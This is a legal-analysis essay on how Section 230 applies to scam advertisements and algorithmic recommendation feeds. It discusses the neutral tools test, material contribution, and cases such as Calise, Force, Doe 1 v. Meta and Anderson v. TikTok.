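Christopher Calise ordered a car engine kit advertised on Facebook, and it never arrived. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy for her toddler and received something completely different. They alleged that Meta, Facebook's owner, had aggressively sought and trained advertisers in China although it knew that nearly 30 per cent of those advertisers' ads broke at least one of its policies. They also alleged that Meta had told employees to ignore violations.

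In the Ninth Circuit's *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Judge Ryan Nelson held that Section 230 barred the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. He found that Meta's efforts to solicit and assist advertisers were "on their face, neutral" and that, although scammers had used them for fraud, the fraud did not result from what Meta did. Like Cecilia Barnes's claim against Yahoo, the plaintiffs' contract claims survived because they relied on an alleged promise, in this case Meta's promise to act against scams. The case has since returned to the Ninth Circuit, where NCLC, a consumer-law group, filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026).

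Nelson relied on the 30 per cent figure to show that most of the advertisements were honest. When he restated it, he counted advertisements that broke any Meta policy as fraudulent. But the proportion is a poor guide to whether Meta contributed to the fraud, whichever way it is counted. Even if 90 per cent of the advertisers had been dishonest, they would still have written the false claims themselves. And Meta would have contributed to the fraud if it had invented the picture of the toy, even if every other advertisement on the site had been honest.

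Who wrote the lie is the better ground for the decision, and it explains why Meta won here and lost in *Vargas*. Meta's sales calls and training helped a scammer reach customers but did not contribute to the deception about the fake engine kit. In *Vargas*, the menu used to exclude parents was itself part of the alleged housing discrimination.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California applied the same distinction to fake investment ads, dismissing a suit against Meta because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the ads (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*). Meta's position is weaker when its software helps write the ad. In *Bouck v. Meta*, Section 230 did not bar a claim based on that allegation (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

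### Knowledge, profit and intent

Calise and Groschen alleged that Meta knew about the scams and tolerated them because they brought in billions of dollars a year. The Ninth Circuit accepted this as true for purposes of the motion and still held that Meta had not contributed materially.

Nelson followed precedent in the opinion but wrote separately that the court should reconsider that precedent. Like Justice Thomas, he objected that courts had stopped distinguishing distributors from publishers. Meta had allegedly encouraged affiliates of known scam accounts to "buy more ads", and Nelson thought that protecting companies that profit from unlawful content encourages wilful blindness. His argument concerns the second condition, publisher treatment, and does not show that a company helps write a scam by knowing about it.

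Knowledge did count in *Vargas* as evidence of what Facebook was offering. A bridal shop may lawfully advertise only to women, but a landlord may not exclude parents. Facebook could not easily claim that it had built its ad-targeting menu for bridal shops while promoting the menu to landlords.

Profit alone has not defeated the neutral-tool defence. The *Liapes* court said that the pursuit of profit never excuses discrimination, but it was discussing whether Facebook had broken California law, not whether Section 230 applied.

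An intent to give existing content a larger or smaller audience has usually made no difference to whether a service is protected, but an intent to obtain unlawful content has mattered in at least two circuits. Judges Chen and Pisano protected services even while assuming that they had deliberately manipulated reviews or rankings. The Tenth Circuit denied protection to Accusearch, which paid for illegally obtained records, and the Second Circuit denied it at the pleading stage to EZ Lynk, which had allegedly recruited makers of illegal software.

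### Whether the word belongs in the test

Section 230 does not mention neutrality. Justice Neil Gorsuch said at the *Gonzalez* argument that the neutral tools test "isn't anywhere in" the statute, and he doubted that algorithms are necessarily neutral, as Howe reports. Schnapper argued that a neutral algorithm does not change how the statute applies, and Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the text does not distinguish neutral algorithms from others. Stewart also said that neutrality "is not part of the 230(c)(1) analysis", though he thought it mattered greatly to whether a company had aided terrorists.

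A related objection is that every ranking reflects a preference. Kagan observed that a service cannot present content without making choices about it. Justice Samuel Alito suggested that YouTube would be organising information unless it displayed its thumbnails purely at random. The objection is serious because the engagement feed's designers preferred reactions to accuracy, and the nurse was harmed as a result. But if "neutral" meant free from preference, no ranking system would be neutral.

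The usual reply is that "neutral" is shorthand for the absence of a material contribution. *Calise* comes close to this with the phrase "neutral tools as to the alleged unlawfulness". On this reading, a tool is neutral only in relation to a particular wrong. A gender menu is neutral in a suit over a fake dating profile but not in one over a housing advertisement hidden from women. This connects the word to the statute, because a service that adds nothing to the wrong is not "responsible" for developing the content. It also answers Goldman (2021), who wrote in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads* that after Orrick's ruling he still had no idea what neutrality meant there.

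The reply succeeds, but it makes the word "neutral" nearly redundant. If "neutral" means that the service did not contribute materially, a judge cannot use neutrality as a reason for finding that it did not. Garland's ruling on the map pins comes close to using it that way. Even *Calise*, after tying neutrality to the alleged unlawfulness, called Meta's efforts neutral "on their face".

Of the four senses, lawful criteria and free user input are useful evidence, because an unlawful criterion or a compulsory answer can itself be the site's contribution to the illegality. Equal treatment is neither sufficient nor necessary for protection. Roommates.com's filter was not protected even though it applied the same rules to all subscribers, and courts have protected search rankings that they assumed to be biased. Agnosticism fits aiding-and-abetting law, where courts decide how far a company joined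 in someone else's wrong.

### Who has to plead and prove it

Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so the service has to prove that it applies. Meta argued in *Calise* that the plaintiffs had given up one of their arguments about the defence, and the Ninth Circuit replied that "the burden is always on the party advancing an affirmative defense".

A complaint about an advertisement or a post usually states that a third party wrote it, which establishes most of the service's Section 230 defense. To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff must then allege facts that make it plausible that the service itself contributed to the content. Calise and Groschen did not do so, and Nelson wrote that "without more allegations" solicitation and assistance did not remove Meta's protection.

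This is difficult for someone who cannot see how the software works. Vargas could not name the advertisements that Facebook had hidden from her. The majority did not require her to, but it was deciding only whether she had a sufficient injury to sue. Because only Facebook had the details, the California court let Liapes plead some facts "upon information and belief", meaning that she believed them but did not know them first-hand. It also refused to consider Facebook's claim that its policies prohibited discriminatory advertising, because that claim was not in her complaint. Facebook could present such evidence later in the case.

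## Personalised recommendations under the material contribution test

Someone who types a locksmith's name into a search engine is asking for pages about that locksmith, but people who open Facebook, YouTube or TikTok usually haven't asked for anything in particular. Software chooses what to show each person by predicting what will hold their attention. Plaintiffs have argued that a service helps to develop a terrorist's video when it delivers the video to the person most likely to act on it. Most federal appeals courts that have considered this argument have rejected it.

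### How the software builds a feed

Companies keep the details secret, but most recommendation algorithms work in roughly the same way.

The software first collects signals about the user. In a 2024 case, the Third Circuit summarised a complaint alleging that TikTok's signals included age and other demographics, online interactions and "other metadata". The software also collects signals about each item, such as its subject, who posted it and how other people have reacted.

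Next, a statistical model trained on what users did in the past estimates the chance that this user will like a given item, comment on it or watch it to the end. The company combines these chances into a single score, using weights it chooses.

The software then sorts the items by score and shows the highest first. It records how the user reacts and uses those reactions as signals for the next round.

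Take a company that counts a comment as worth five likes, so that

score = chance of a like + 5 × chance of a comment

Its software has two videos to place, one about gardening and one that recruits for a terrorist group.

| Visitor | Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Gardening | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Anna | Recruitment | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
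| Ben | Gardening | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Ben | Recruitment | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Carol | Gardening | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| Carol | Recruitment | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Anna sees the gardening video first, and Ben, who has watched similar material before, sees the recruitment video first. Neither searched for anything. Carol sees the recruitment video first because of the weight the company gives to comments. If a comment counted the same as a like, her scores would be 0.102 for gardening and 0.07 for recruitment, and the order would reverse. The company's choice of weight has this effect even if nobody there has heard of the video.

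Whatever the weights, the video itself is the same for all three visitors. The courts that protect recommendations have relied heavily on that fact.

### What the software did in four cases

The leading opinion is the Second Circuit's *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019). Hamas attacked five Americans in Israel between 2014 and 2016, killing four of them. The survivor and the victims' families sued Facebook under federal anti-terrorism law. They alleged that Hamas had posted messages encouraging such attacks, that the attackers had seen them, and that Facebook's software had sent this material to the attackers' newsfeeds. Facebook also suggested new friends to its users, based on factors such as shared groups, location and mutual friends.

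The families called this "matchmaking" and said that publishers do not do it. Judge Christopher Droney, writing for the majority, answered that publishers have always matched speakers with audiences. A site that puts a post on its homepage is recommending it to everyone who visits, and sites had long chosen material by a visitor's location or language. Facebook's software might make more and better matches, but Droney thought it would turn Section 230 "upside down" if publishers lost their protection by becoming "especially adept" at publishing.

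He then considered whether Facebook had developed the posts. Facebook did not edit them or suggest edits. It required users to supply only a name, telephone number and email address, which it did not publish. Its software passed the posts on unaltered and chose their readers by "objective factors" that applied equally to posts about soccer, Picasso or plumbers. The families argued that the software made Hamas's posts more visible and more usable, but Droney replied that making information more available is part of publishing. They also argued that the case should continue because discovery might show that Facebook was a developer, but Droney held that a court may dismiss at the outset when the complaint itself shows that Section 230 applies.

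In a footnote, he limited what he meant by neutral. He wrote that Section 230 does not require software to treat all content alike, and that Facebook could demote or block posts it found objectionable. He concluded only that the families had not plausibly alleged that Facebook boosted terrorist content "primarily on the basis of its subject matter". He assumed, without deciding, that such boosting could count as development.

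The material contribution test fits this kind of claim poorly. In a defamation case, the wrong lies in the words, but the families complained that Facebook had provided Hamas with a service, and delivering Hamas's posts to sympathetic readers was a large part of that service. If providing it was wrongful, the software contributed directly to the wrong. Droney avoided the problem by asking what made the content "itself" unlawful. Facebook lost in *Vargas* on different reasoning, because housing law forbids choosing an audience on certain grounds and anti-terrorism law has no such rule.

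The Ninth Circuit protected a much smaller site three weeks later in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). The Experience Project let people post anonymously in groups organised around shared experiences. It recommended groups based on users' posts and other attributes, using machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data. It also e-mailed users when someone posted in a group. Wesley Greer used the site to look for heroin and met a dealer there. He died after buying heroin that contained fentanyl, and his mother sued.

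The court held that recommendations and notifications help users communicate and "are not content in and of themselves". On development, it noted that the site had given users blank boxes to write in, without telling them what to write or requiring them to post anything in particular. The recommendations may have helped the two men find each other but had nothing to do with what made the dealer's offer illegal.

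The families in *Force* and Greer's mother asked the Supreme Court to hear their cases together. Schnapper and Tolchin argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that "publisher" covers only traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to accept a submission. The Court declined both cases in 2020.

Two years later, Eric Schnapper returned with *Reynaldo Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2021). Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, had died in the ISIS attacks on Paris in November 2015, and her family claimed that YouTube had recommended ISIS videos to people likely to find them appealing. They also argued that Google had made a new "mosaic" by surrounding each video with advertisements and other videos chosen for the viewer. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. It agreed with the Second Circuit that the algorithms had treated ISIS videos no differently from other people's videos.

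Section 230 did not bar one of the family's claims, which alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS. That claim did not depend on anything ISIS published, but it failed for other reasons.

In 2022 the Ninth Circuit voted not to rehear the case, with Judge Ronald Gould dissenting. The Supreme Court then took it, and many people expected the Court's first interpretation of Section 230. But on 18 May 2023 the Court decided *Taamneh*, which made the family's anti-terrorism claims look hopeless whether or not Section 230 applied. The same day, it set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment in *Gonzalez* and sent the case back, declining to address Section 230 because the complaint seemed to state little if any plausible claim. The 2021 opinion is therefore no longer binding, although the Supreme Court did not say it was wrong.

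The Fourth Circuit adopted the majority view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). M.P. is the daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of nine Black worshippers whom Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's software, designed to maximise engagement, had led Roof to kill by feeding him white supremacist material. The court compared Facebook to a newspaper editor choosing stories for the front page and held that deciding which content to show a reader is part of publishing. The Fourth Circuit's narrow reading of publisher treatment in *Henderson* did not help M.P., because her claim depended on the posts being hateful. The court relied mainly on publisher treatment, so the case is better authority on what publishers do than on what counts as development.

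### "Social rewards" in Myanmar

In these four cases, the plaintiffs complained mainly about what the software did with existing posts. The plaintiffs in *Doe 1 v. Meta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 28 April 2026, also argued that the software had taught people what to write.

The plaintiffs were two women from the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in Myanmar. Military and civilian forces had attacked Rohingya villages and driven out the inhabitants. The women sued on behalf of a class of victims and asked for at least $150 billion. According to their complaint, Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011, and tens of millions of people gained access because Meta arranged for telephone companies to install it on new phones. Meta had too few moderators competent to monitor posts there, and users could report posts only in English.

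The main allegation concerned an algorithm that Facebook introduced in 2009. It promoted posts that people reacted to, and people react more to posts that play on negative emotions. When someone posted a hateful story about the Rohingya and received likes, comments and shares, the software would show the story to more people, who would add more reactions. The complaint called these reactions "social rewards" and alleged that they encouraged the author to post more hatred.

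The trial judge had dismissed the case because it was filed too late. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, points out that the dismissal did not mention Section 230. The Ninth Circuit affirmed on Section 230 instead. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion first held, following *Dyroff*, that choosing which posts to show people is a publisher's work, whether or not they asked to see them. It then gave three reasons why Meta had not developed the posts.

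The first was that Facebook gave users "something along the lines of blank text boxes", a phrase from *Dyroff*. It did not tell them what to write, urge them to write anything violent or make them post particular content to use the site. This distinguishes Facebook from Roommates.com, which had compulsory menus. But it is a weaker answer to the plaintiffs' theory, which was about what happened after a user filled in the box, because a site that gives no instructions can still influence what users write by rewarding some posts more than others.

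Nelson's second reason was equal treatment. He found no plausible allegation that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others, so he called the system of rewards neutral "on [its] face", a phrase from the Ninth Circuit's ruling on scam advertisements in *Calise*. The complaint did allege that Meta had adjusted its algorithms to boost negative content over neutral or positive content, which seems to be a rule about content. But most negative posts are lawful, and the complaint also made clear that Meta did this to increase engagement, not because it preferred hateful posts.

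For this second point, Nelson cited the 2021 *Gonzalez* opinion without mentioning that the Supreme Court had set it aside. *Dyroff* is still binding and supports the result, so the omission probably made no difference. But the equal-treatment argument has less authority behind it than Nelson's opinion suggests.

The third reason, which concerns the source of the illegality, is the best. Nelson wrote that even if the algorithm and the rewards encouraged people to post, nothing in the design contributed to what made the posts "illegal or actionable". Users created the hateful posts and other users liked them, and Facebook would have used the same process to promote a popular post about something harmless, such as a recipe.

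Nelson also noted that the complaint did not allege that Meta had "singled out or selected violence-prone users" to post violent content. He cited *Huon*, in which Gawker's employees had allegedly written some of the comments themselves.

All three judges said, in concurrences they wrote or joined, that the court's precedents protect too much. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of eleven judges, which could overrule those precedents. By June, Meta was opposing the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. For Part of the Appeal's *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?*, a blogger checked the 31 eligible judges' votes in earlier cases. Ten seemed inclined to narrow Section 230 and six to leave it alone, while the other 15 were hard to classify. A simulation based on these guesses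 gave a 59 per cent chance of narrowing, which the blogger called roughly a coin flip.

The court does not appear to have granted a rehearing. On 3 November 2026, three other judges cited *Doe 1* in the Ninth Circuit's non-precedential decision in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026). They would hardly have done so if the larger panel had taken the case, since that normally strips the earlier opinion of its authority. They also held that *Dyroff* is still good law and that Section 230 barred a sex-trafficking victim's claim that Instagram's recommendations had encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable people.

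### The argument for protecting recommendations

Droney's argument depends mainly on his homepage comparison. Every service that hosts more material than one person can read has to put some of it first. Showing the newest posts first is a choice, and so is showing English posts to people who read English. If choosing well made software a developer, a court would have to decide how good the choices must be, and nothing in the statute helps it do that.

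Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who proposed Section 230, made a historical version of this argument in a brief filed in *Gonzalez* in January 2023. They wrote that websites were already curating other people's posts in 1996 and that modern recommendation systems descend directly from those efforts. They added that Congress drafted the law to cover future methods of presenting content.

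Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a law 27 years after passing it, so the brief's reasoning matters more than who signed it. The statute's definition of an access software provider gives that reasoning some support, but only on the first of the three conditions.

The brief's supporters left open the possibility that software can develop content. CDT (2023), a digital-rights group that also filed a brief in the case, accepted that Section 230 does not shield a service that is even partly responsible for developing the information at issue. *Vargas* and *Liapes* show how a service can become responsible, because Facebook supplied the forbidden grounds for choosing an audience.

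There is also a practical argument for protecting recommendations. A company liable for everything it recommends would have to check all of it or recommend nothing, and Congress wrote Section 230 partly to save services from having to check every post.

Goldman thinks *Doe 1* sounds like a straightforward Section 230 case, despite the terrible facts. He is right under Ninth Circuit precedent. But the allegation about rewards is harder to dismiss than the one about ranking, and the earlier cases do not fully resolve it.

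### When a reward becomes a request

Accusearch and LeadClick lost their protection by getting other people to supply unlawful material. EZ Lynk lost its protection at the pleading stage for the same reason. In *Force*, the court read *LeadClick* to mean that a service may be a developer if it "encourages or advises users to provide the specific actionable content".

Rewarding a behaviour is an effective way to encourage it. If hateful posts reliably bring a user attention and recipes don't, the user will learn to write hateful posts without being told to. The Rohingya plaintiffs were in effect arguing that Facebook solicited hateful posts by rewarding them with attention.

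The best reply is that editors have always rewarded contributors through selection. Anyone submitting a post to TheDirty could see what kind Nik Richie liked, and the Sixth Circuit still held that Section 230 protected him. A letters page that prints only the angriest letters will receive angrier letters. If rewarding people through selection counted as solicitation, every editor would be soliciting whatever they tend to print, and very little would remain of the rule that choosing what to publish is protected.

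That reply works for Facebook as the complaint described it. The Second and Tenth Circuits both say that "specific" encouragement can amount to development, and the 2009 algorithm's reward was not specific, because it went to any post that people reacted to. Accusearch, by contrast, paid for records that its researchers could hardly obtain lawfully.

Facebook might have used a more specific formula, such as five points for an angry reaction and one for a like, which would reward anger. People are also angry about real injustices, so even this formula would not reward unlawful posts as such. Extra points for hostility to a named ethnic group, or a cash bonus for such posts, would come much closer to doing so. Nelson's equal-treatment answer would not cover either. The footnote in *Force* leaves the question open.

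His answer about the source of the illegality might not cover them either, for a reason *Doe 1* does not address. Promoting an existing post does not change its contents, but a reward may cause someone to write a post they otherwise would not have written, or to write a nastier one. The service has then affected what the post says, though only through its author's decision. Nelson noted that the plaintiffs' two theories "fold together", since people react to posts because Facebook promotes them and Facebook promotes posts because people react to them. That is a fair description of the feed, but it also let the court deal with the theory about writing mostly by citing cases about ranking.

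To separate the two, a future plaintiff would need facts that usually only the company has, such as which reactions the formula counted, how much weight each had, and what the company's own research had found about their effect on users.

### Harm that does not depend on anyone's post

Plaintiffs who fail under the material contribution test often turn to *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit let a product-design claim proceed. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. The parents of two of the men sued Snap. They alleged that Snapchat gave out trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and that many users believed it would reward a speed above 100.

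That complaint also concerned rewards, but Snap had created the filter itself. The danger came from the driving, and would have been the same if the young men had never sent the picture. Snap could have removed the filter without reading, deleting or changing any user's message.

In *Doe 1*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished *Lemmon* because the speeding "was not mediated by third-party content", whereas the violence in Myanmar allegedly came from what people read in other people's posts. Nelson added that the rewards on Facebook came from other users' reactions. This second distinction is weaker, since Facebook designed the system that counted the reactions, displayed them and used them to choose an audience. The first distinction is enough, because without the hateful posts the same feed would have delivered harmless content, such as recipes and family photographs.

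It helps to ask whether the harm would have occurred if every post on the service had been harmless. In that case, Greer would not have met a dealer, and M.P.'s allegation that Facebook radicalised Roof would make no sense. A claim that a feed keeps a child awake until three in the morning, whatever it shows, is much closer to *Lemmon*. The plaintiffs in *California v. Meta* make roughly this kind of claim. However, a feed keeps people awake only if its posts interest them, and Meta will probably argue this.

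The November 2026 ruling on Instagram shows how narrowly the Ninth Circuit now reads *Lemmon*. The plaintiff argued that Meta should have verified the age and identity of people who opened accounts. The judges held that Section 230 barred this claim because such checks are "not independent" of Meta's role as a publisher, whereas Snap's duty not to encourage dangerous driving had been fully independent of Snap's publishing role. The only design claim they let go ahead alleged that Instagram had no adequate way to report sex trafficking. Meta could provide a better reporting tool without necessarily having to monitor users' posts.

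## Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

The plaintiffs in *Force*, *Dyroff* and *Doe 1* lost partly because the software had added nothing to other people's posts. Under a rival argument, this is true but irrelevant, because the recommendation is a separate piece of information that the platform alone provided. A platform sued for recommending a dangerous video would then be sued over its own statement, whoever developed the video.

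The argument has four premises:

1. Section 230 protects a service only from claims over information that someone else provided.
2. A recommendation communicates something that the recommended item does not, such as "we think you will like this".
3. The platform's software produces that message, so the message belongs to the platform.
4. The plaintiff is suing over the recommendation, and not over the item's presence on the platform.

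If all four are true, Section 230 does not bar the claim. Nobody disputes that the law covers only other people's information. Judges disagree about whether a recommendation is a separate message from the video it recommends, and whether a plaintiff can sue over the recommendation without in effect suing over the video.

### The matchmaker

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann made the first influential version of the argument in 2019, when he dissented in part in *Force*. He imagined an author who gets a call from an acquaintance. The acquaintance has read everything that the author and another writer have published, and he thinks the two would get along. He passes on the other writer's contact details and a link to her work, and in the following days he calls again with more names. Katzmann thought we might call this man a matchmaker but not the publisher of the other writers' books.

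In Katzmann's view, Facebook did much the same when it suggested friends, groups and posts, because it was telling a particular user that it expected her to like them. He added that if an outside company had obtained Facebook's data, analyzed it with its own software and written to users suggesting new friends, nobody would treat that company as the publisher of the users' information. He would have sent the case back to the trial court, though he doubted that the families could connect the software to the attacks.

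The telephone call is a good comparison for friend suggestions. When Facebook suggests that two strangers connect, no user has said anything about the pair, so the suggestion can only have come from Facebook. The comparison is worse for a feed. The acquaintance in the example only passed on a link, but a feed delivers the post itself, and the message "you may like this" is barely noticeable beside it.

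### Curated feeds as expression

Five years later, the argument gained new support from a Supreme Court case that was not about Section 230. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts, and trade groups challenged the laws under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment applies to a feed. A platform that removes some posts, ranks the rest and attaches warnings is turning other people's expression into its "own curated speech products", as a newspaper editor does, even when it uses an algorithm to do so.

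The Court did not consider feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, without applying any content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that such feeds might not be expressive. Many recommendation systems are close to this type, so the Court's reservation applies widely.

### Nylah Anderson's case

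In *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* (2024), the Third Circuit Court of Appeals relied on *Moody* to deny a platform Section 230 protection. TikTok's software had put a "Blackout Challenge" video on the For You Page of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. The challenge dared viewers to choke themselves until they passed out and to film it. Nylah imitated the video and died. Her mother sued TikTok for negligence and for supplying a defective product, alleging that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading, that its software was sending it to children, and that several children had already died.

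The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. Judge Patty Shwartz, writing for two of the three appeal judges, reinstated the claims that were based on TikTok's recommendations. The mother's lawyers had argued, much as Katzmann did, that TikTok combines other people's videos into a product and so tells each user that the stream will interest them. Shwartz reasoned that the Supreme Court in *Moody* had called making such a product the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, and "it follows that doing so amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too."

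The judges did not have to decide whether TikTok's feed was the kind whose status *Moody* had left open, because TikTok conceded that the complaint described an algorithm "indistinguishable" from those in *Moody*. A platform that does not concede this and says its feed only follows what users do could try to distinguish the case.

Shwartz limited the ruling in a footnote. The court reached its conclusion "specifically because" the recommendation did not depend on any particular input from Nylah. If she had found the video by searching, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content than a promoter of it, but the court did not decide that case. This limit may explain how *Anderson* is consistent with the same court's approval of Google's search rankings in *Obado*, but it does not come from *Moody*. Under *Moody*'s reasoning, a ranked list of search results looks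 just as expressive as a ranked feed, because search software also selects and ranks. The limit is also hard to apply. If a user follows an account that posts stunts and one of its videos turns up in her feed, she has given the software some input, but the court did not explain how specific the input has to be.

The court acknowledged that its holding might be in tension with *Green*, its own 2003 ruling on America Online, and might depart from other circuits' rulings before *Moody*. It distinguished *Green* because that case involved no algorithmic recommendations.

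### Expression that someone else provided

*Anderson* depends on applying First Amendment reasoning to Section 230, and the court gave little argument for doing so. The First Amendment question in *Moody* was whether a state may interfere with a platform's choices. The Section 230 question is who provided the information for which the plaintiff wants to hold the platform liable. These questions can have different answers. Copyright law, for example, treats the editor of a poetry anthology as the author of the selection and arrangement, but not of the poems. A platform can likewise express itself by choosing videos that other people made. The Court seems to have assumed this in *Moody*, since it said that choosing content is speech activity even when the content "comes from third parties".

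Treating expressive selection as the platform's own speech would also defeat the purpose of Section 230. Under *Moody*, removing posts is expression, and Prodigy lost in *Stratton Oakmont* largely because it removed posts. If that selection turned the remaining posts into Prodigy's own speech, Prodigy would still lose today, which everyone agrees Section 230 was meant to prevent. Publishers have always had First Amendment rights in what they select, and Section 230 is most useful to services that act like publishers, because it stops courts from treating them as publishers.

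Justice Thomas has complained, in a passage the Third Circuit quoted, that platforms are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when they face liability. The complaint has some force as a point about fairness, but the platforms' position is not contradictory, because Congress can give online services a protection that it does not give newspapers.

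A defender of *Anderson* could answer that only the recommendation is TikTok's speech, and that the videos still belong to the people who posted them. Prodigy would then keep its protection for the posts. But the plaintiff could then sue only over a message like "we think this will interest you". That message is harmless above a gardening video and may even be true above a dangerous one, so the plaintiff needs the video to explain the harm. The court seems to have recognized this problem, since it wrote in another footnote that TikTok's first-party speech "captures certain third-party speech". But if the recommendation includes the video in this way, the distinction between them can no longer protect Prodigy.

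The plaintiff's best reply is that a platform can be liable for recommending a video even if the recommendation is not speech. A babysitter who hands a ten-year-old a stranger's video of the challenge did not make the video, but she may be at fault for handing it over. A jury would have to watch the video to see why that was careless, but this would not make her its author or require anyone to call her act expressive. This is a respectable argument for liability, but *Moody* does not support it. The argument depends on publisher treatment, meaning whether a duty not to show certain videos to certain people is a publisher's duty, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Dyroff*, or an ordinary duty of care.

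If state law forbids sending a known deadly challenge to children, the choice of audience is part of the violation, and the platform made that choice. This reasoning resembles *Vargas*, where Facebook lost Section 230 protection because housing law regulates who may see an advertisement. None of the *Anderson* judges decided whether Pennsylvania law forbids sending such a challenge to children.

### Publishers and distributors

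Judge Paul Matey, the third member of the panel, would also have let most of the case go ahead, but for different reasons. He warned that the term "first-party speech" mixes statutory and constitutional language and can confuse two meanings of "speech". He relied on the old distinction between publishers and distributors, which Justice Thomas had argued for in 2020.

Matey began with telegraph companies, which were ordinarily not responsible for the messages they sent but could be liable if they knew a message was harmful. An operator who transmits "John is a crook" cannot tell that it is libelous without knowing that John is honest. The courts in the CompuServe and Prodigy cases also made liability depend on whether a company was a publisher or a distributor. Congress then wrote that a service shall not be treated as "the publisher". Matey concluded that Congress had removed the liability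 a publisher bears even when it doesn't know the content is harmful, but had left distributor liability in place.

Matey found support in subsection (c)(2), which lists particular things that services may do without liability, such as removing obscene material in good faith. Such a list would be strange if (c)(1) already protected almost everything a service does. TikTok replied that the definition of an access software provider mentions organising content. Matey answered that a definition confers no immunity, although he accepted that a service does not become a content provider just by organising other people's content. That concession is hard to reconcile with the majority's opinion.

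On Matey's reading, Nylah's mother could sue TikTok for continuing to host the videos once it knew that children were dying, and for its targeted recommendations of videos it knew to be harmful, but not for the mere presence of the videos on the platform. His approach is wider than the majority's because it covers hosting as well as recommending, but narrower because it depends on what the company knew.

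| What a platform does with a dangerous video | Ninth Circuit precedent | *Anderson* majority | Judge Matey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts it without knowing of the danger | Protected | Not decided | Protected |
| Keeps hosting it after learning of the danger | Protected | Not decided | Not protected |
| Shows it to a user who searched for it | Protected | Not decided, with a hint of protection | Not discussed |
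| Recommends it, knowing of the danger, to a child who did not search | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The historical argument is strong, but the wording is less clear than Matey suggests. In defamation law, a distributor is liable for passing on a libel, and passing it on is a form of publication. *Zeran* relied on this when it called distributor liability a kind of publisher liability, and Matey admitted that some older sources blur the two. *Zeran* also raised the practical objection that a service liable on notice would delete whatever anyone complained about, since it could not investigate every complaint.

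This objection is strongest in defamation cases, because the company running the message board cannot find out whether the dentist really reuses needles. It is weaker when the danger is obvious from the video itself, as with the Blackout Challenge. But a court that accepts Matey's reading of "publisher" would have to apply it to both kinds of case.

The Rohingya plaintiffs made the same argument in *Doe 1*. The Ninth Circuit called it "a distinction without a difference" because the court had to follow earlier panels that had rejected the distinction.

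### Whether personalisation matters

The three *Doe 1* judges explained in two concurrences why they thought the court's precedents too protective of platforms. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit publishing to deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, and would exclude promoting content or introducing users to one another. One of her examples was *Doe v. Grindr* (2025). A boy had sued a dating app for matching him with adult men, and the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the app because the matching was neutral. Berzon wrote that she struggled to see any relationship between matching people by their location and traditional publishing.

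She also agreed with *Anderson* that a recommendation is the platform's own speech. Without the precedents, she would have held that Section 230 did not bar the claims against Meta.

Judge Nelson, who wrote the court's opinion, agreed that algorithms had received too much protection and asked why they should have any after *Moody*. But he was more cautious than Berzon, acknowledging that whether a feed is speech under the First Amendment is "distinct from" whether it is first-party content under Section 230, and that neither his court nor the Supreme Court had reconciled the two questions. He also thought the Rohingya claims would probably fail even without Section 230, because he doubted that Facebook is a "product" under product liability law.

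Nelson and Berzon disagreed about which feeds fall outside the statute. Nelson thought a feed tailored to each user's habits is further from traditional publishing than one that ranks posts by all users' reactions. He called Facebook's 2009 algorithm "antediluvian" and wanted the court to wait for a case about a modern one. Berzon saw no difference, because she thought a recommendation carries a message from the company whether it comes from personalised software, a formula that maximises engagement or a person. She also noted that the complaint alleged some personalisation.

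Katzmann's theory favours Nelson, since a personalised recommendation implies "you, specifically, will like this" and a list of popular posts does not. *Moody* weakens his position, because the more closely a feed follows each user's own behaviour, the more it resembles the kind that the Supreme Court declined to call expressive. Nelson partly recognised this when he said that the court might also wait for a case in which a platform boosted posts according to its own values. Boosting posts in this way is different from personalising a feed. A highly personalised feed may reflect no view of what people ought to see, whereas an editor's front page reflects little else, even though every reader gets the same one. Nelson's best candidate for such a case was TikTok, which he thought both personalised its feed and pushed a political message.

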